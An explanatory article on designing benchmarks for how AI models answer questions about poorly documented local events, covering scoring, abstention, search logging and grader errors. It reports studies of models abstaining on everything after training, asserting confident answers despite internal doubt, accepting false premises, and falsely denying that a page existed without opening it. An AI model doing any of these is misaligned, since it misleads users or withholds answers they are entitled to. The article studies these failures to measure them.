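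## How to test answers about thinly recorded events

Developers need to test a model on local events to find out whether training has improved its answers about them, but the tests covered so far leave out important cases. PhantomBench's events are all invented, LocalBench covers only documented facts, and Kale's Marathi questions came from news reports. CROWN-QA tests whether silence justifies a "no", but it supplies the evidence and doesn't cover local news. A better test can borrow from three others: one that penalises errors, one that includes unanswerable questions and one that checks where a model looked.

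### Subtracting wrong answers from right ones

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models on 6,000 expert-level questions about business, law, health and three other fields. The models couldn't search, and their instructions said that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, so the confidence threshold is 50%, which is too low for a claim about someone's arrest.

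In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* scored above 0, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. The leading models now score much higher. On v1.1, the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, even though the company removed questions that had become too easy.

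The test also reports a hallucination rate, i/(p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the replies that weren't correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. That rate and its score of 54 imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. In 2025, GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong.

Developers now have a reason to care about these errors. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, the test's accuracy score makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, and its score for avoiding hallucinations makes up another 5%.

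Jackson and colleagues took every question from an authoritative publication, so a high score shows that a model can detect when it lacks a documented fact. The same model might still deny that a harvest supper took place if nobody documented it.

### Questions that models shouldn't answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of these have a false premise, some lack a necessary detail, and some have an answer that changed after the model's training cutoff.

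Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where such training is meant to help. Their written reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite.

Newer results are similar, at least for smaller models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion weights on questions from AbstentionBench and on mathematics problems with a number missing. The reasoning versions again abstained less reliably than either the ordinary versions or people. The reasoning versions needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to detect the missing information, but then continued. A training reward that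 penalised this extra reasoning improved abstention by 14.7% on average, so developers can at least partly correct the problem.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran parts of AbstentionBench on three leading models from late 2025. The questions closest to the Jurilovca case were those whose answers had changed since the training cutoff. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained 73% of the time, GPT-5.2 36% and Gemini 3 20%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 56 questions, but the differences are large.

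AbstentionBench counts any reply that communicates uncertainty as an abstention. "I doubt the explosion happened, because the regional news would have covered it" would therefore count the same as "I don't know", so the benchmark can't show whether an uncertain answer favors the correct conclusion.

### Checking where the model looked

*GroundEval* includes a group of questions, called the Silence track, about whether something happened in a simulated company, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. Each question comes with a hidden list of the places where a record would be. The software logs what the model searches and opens, then calculates

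0.30 × answer score + 0.70 × search score

A model that correctly answers "no" without looking anywhere can therefore earn no more than 0.30.

In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that nobody had created a certain page. The page existed, but the model had never opened it. It scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its search, or 0.191 overall. Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5 graded the same reply from the question and the text alone, and gave it 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 gave DeepSeek credit for checking all the activity on that date.

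DeepSeek's average answer score was lower with access to the records (0.359) than without it (0.487), though there were only 39 questions.

The simulated company has a complete log of events, so a model that searches every listed place and finds nothing is right to answer "no". A model could search just as thoroughly for the village supper and still be wrong to answer "no". A local test can use the same kind of search log, but its correct answers have to come from a source the model can't search.

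### Four events in one place

A tester can do this with matched sets of events. Each set covers one village or district and contains a well-reported event, a real event with a thin record, an invented but plausible event, and a cancelled one. Because all four belong to the same place, differences in the answers can't come from the model knowing one place better than another. Here is a set for an imaginary village:

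| Event | What is online | How the tester knows the truth | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flower show took place. | A report in the regional paper | The organiser's account | Confirm |
| The harvest supper took place. | Nothing | The hall's bookings diary and two guests | Abstain, or give an estimate and explain that such suppers are seldom reported |
| The quiz night is invented. | Nothing | The diary shows no booking, and the caretaker remembers the hall being shut | The same as for the supper |
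| The organisers cancelled the summer fair. | Several posters and one short cancellation notice | The organiser's account | Deny, and cite the notice |

The bookings diary is important because it covers every evening. A resident's failure to remember a quiz night is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. If there is no diary, as for a street party, the tester should ask several people who would have known about the event.

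The best reply is the same for the real supper and the invented quiz night because the assistant has the same evidence about both. Testers can also use this to check their questions. If models assign much higher probabilities to the real suppers than to the invented quiz nights, either a record of the suppers has appeared online or the wording reveals which events are invented.

Some sets should also include an invented event that the news would certainly have covered, such as a fatal explosion. The best reply to whether it happened is "very probably not". Without such cases, a model that abstained whenever it found no report would look ideal, and the test couldn't show whether the model can tell when a lack of reports is evidence that an event didn't happen.

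### Eight versions of each question

The tester should ask about each event in neutral wording and in wording that assumes the event happened, with and without web search, and in both the local language and English. That makes eight versions per event and 32 per set of four events. A hundred sets would need 3,200 replies from each model but cover only 100 places, so the tester should calculate margins of error from the number of places.

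The two wordings matter because models tend to go along with what a question assumes. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put about 13,000 claims to models in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% with the most demanding wording. Stronger wording also made models agree more often with true claims. A tester who used only leading questions would therefore overestimate a model's accuracy on real events and underestimate it on invented ones.

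Test questions should also resemble what people ask. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested ten models on questions with and without an opening description of a game player's situation. The models correctly abstained on 50.9% of the unanswerable questions with the description and 57.4% without it. Someone asking about the summer fair might likewise mention two children and an hour's drive, so a test that leaves out such details could overstate how cautious an assistant is.

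Native speakers should write the local-language versions, because translation software may garble the name of a hall or a street. For events after a model's training cutoff, the test without search measures only whether the model either replies that its training data can't contain the answer or gives a sensible estimate.

### Scoring models that don't look at the question

Testers can check a scoring method by scoring a model that would obviously be useless with it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images and documents, did this with simple strategies such as abstaining at random.

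Imagine one model that always abstains and another that always confirms. A tester gives them 100 matched sets, or 400 events, of which 200 took place. For comparison, here are the answers of a third imaginary model, which is cautious but not perfect:

| Event | Confirms | Denies | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-reported | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Real, thin record | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Invented | 5 | 10 | 85 |
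| Cancelled | 10 | 60 | 30 |

The tester also asks each model for the chance that the event took place, so that the expected calibration error (ECE) can include abstentions. Suppose the model that always abstains gives 50% every time, and the model that always confirms gives 95%. The cautious model gives 95% when it confirms, 5% when it denies and 50% when it abstains.

| Measure | Always abstains | Always confirms | Cautious |
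|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 50% | 41% |
| Abstention rate | 100% | 0% | 53% |
| AA-Omniscience score | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| False confirmations, out of 200 events that didn't take place | 0 | 200 | 15 |
| False denials, out of 200 events that did | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Needless abstentions, out of 200 events that the online record settles | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Accuracy alone ranks the model that always confirms highest, although it would send people to 200 events that didn't take place. If 300 of the 400 events had taken place, its accuracy would have been 75%. Abstention rate alone ranks the model that never answers highest, and so does ECE, because exactly half of the events took place. The AA-Omniscience score correctly ranks the cautious model highest, but it gives 0 to both useless models, the one that always confirms and the one that never answers.

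A developer could accidentally train a model to abstain on everything. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining could have this result. A developer who checked only for false confirmations would find none and think the training had worked perfectly.

Testers should therefore report false confirmations, false denials, needless abstentions and ECE together. An abstention is needless only if the available evidence settles the question, so abstaining on the supper isn't an error. In the example, the evidence settles the questions about the flower show and the summer fair, and would settle the one about the explosion. Testers should give the first three figures separately for each kind of event, wording and language, and for answers with and without search. An average could easily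 hide that a model does well in English and badly in Romanian.

A model with a broken search tool can also look careful, because it will abstain on every question, including the one about the quiz night. *AgentAbstain* (2026) deals with a similar problem by pairing each task that a model should carry out with one that it should decline. One of its measures counts restraint only in pairs where the model succeeded at the first task. A local test could likewise report how often a model abstains on the quiz night in sets where it correctly confirmed the flower show.

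None of these measures covers whether the reply tells the user who said what. For the summer fair, the tester should also record whether the reply cites the cancellation notice, describes it accurately and says who posted it. The search log would show whether the model had opened the notice.

### Publishing the questions

If a tester publishes the set above, both the supper and the quiz night will be mentioned online. An assistant that searches the web could then find the answers, and later models might learn them in training.

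Artificial Analysis has published some of its AA-Omniscience questions and kept others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two groups correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so publication doesn't seem to have distorted the results. But the models in that test can't search, and the answers were already in print. Publishing a page about an event that previously had no pages makes a much bigger difference.

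It is safer to publish the method and a few retired test sets, and to keep the rest private. Even a private set can go out of date, because someone may later post photographs of an event. The tester should therefore search for every event again on the day of the test and save copies of the results.

For the same reason, a tester who wants to use misleading posters shouldn't put fake ones on the web, where real people might believe them. The tester can instead give the model a private search tool that returns saved pages.

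### Truth that isn't on the web

Collecting questions and answers from the web takes much less work than telephoning caretakers, but it excludes every event that left no record there. A model could do very well on thousands of such questions without ever being asked about a real supper that went unreported online.

Paper records also have gaps. A parish that keeps a bookings diary is probably better organised than one that doesn't, and its events may be more likely to appear online. Residents who agree to help may also attend more events than most. Testers should look for informal events too, and record how they confirmed every event so that others can see which kinds are missing.

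### Graders that make the same mistake

An AI grader with web access might search for the supper, find nothing and mark a correct confirmation as false. It would then be treating the lack of search results as proof that the supper didn't happen, which is one of the errors the test is meant to detect. The high marks for DeepSeek's false "no" show that a grader without access to the truth can also reward a wrong denial that sounds careful.

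The grader should only label whether a reply confirms the claim, denies it, abstains or gives an estimate. It shouldn't decide what happened, because the tester already knows that. Ordinary software can then compare the label with the truth.

Graders make mistakes even on this simpler task. AbstentionBench's grader correctly recognised whether a reply was an abstention 88% of the time. If a grader mislabelled 12% of confirmations and 12% of other replies, a model that confirmed 5% of invented events would appear to confirm about 16%, because the grader would count some of its abstentions as confirmations. People should check a sample of the labels in every language, especially for replies that both confirm an event and express doubt, such as "Yes, it's on Saturday, but check with the organiser".

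### Protecting private people

Residents who help with the test should know what it is for, and the tester should keep their names out of the questions. In a small village, a date and a job title may be enough to identify someone.

Testers need to take the most care with claims about arrests. If a tester invents the arrest of "the pharmacist" in a village with only one, the tester is accusing a real person, and the company that runs the assistant may store the accusation. The tester could invent a name and check that nobody in the area has it, but models may respond differently to an unfamiliar name than to a real one. Volunteers could instead ask assistants about themselves, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen did. This would show whether an assistant makes up accusations against real people, and the tester wouldn't have to write any.
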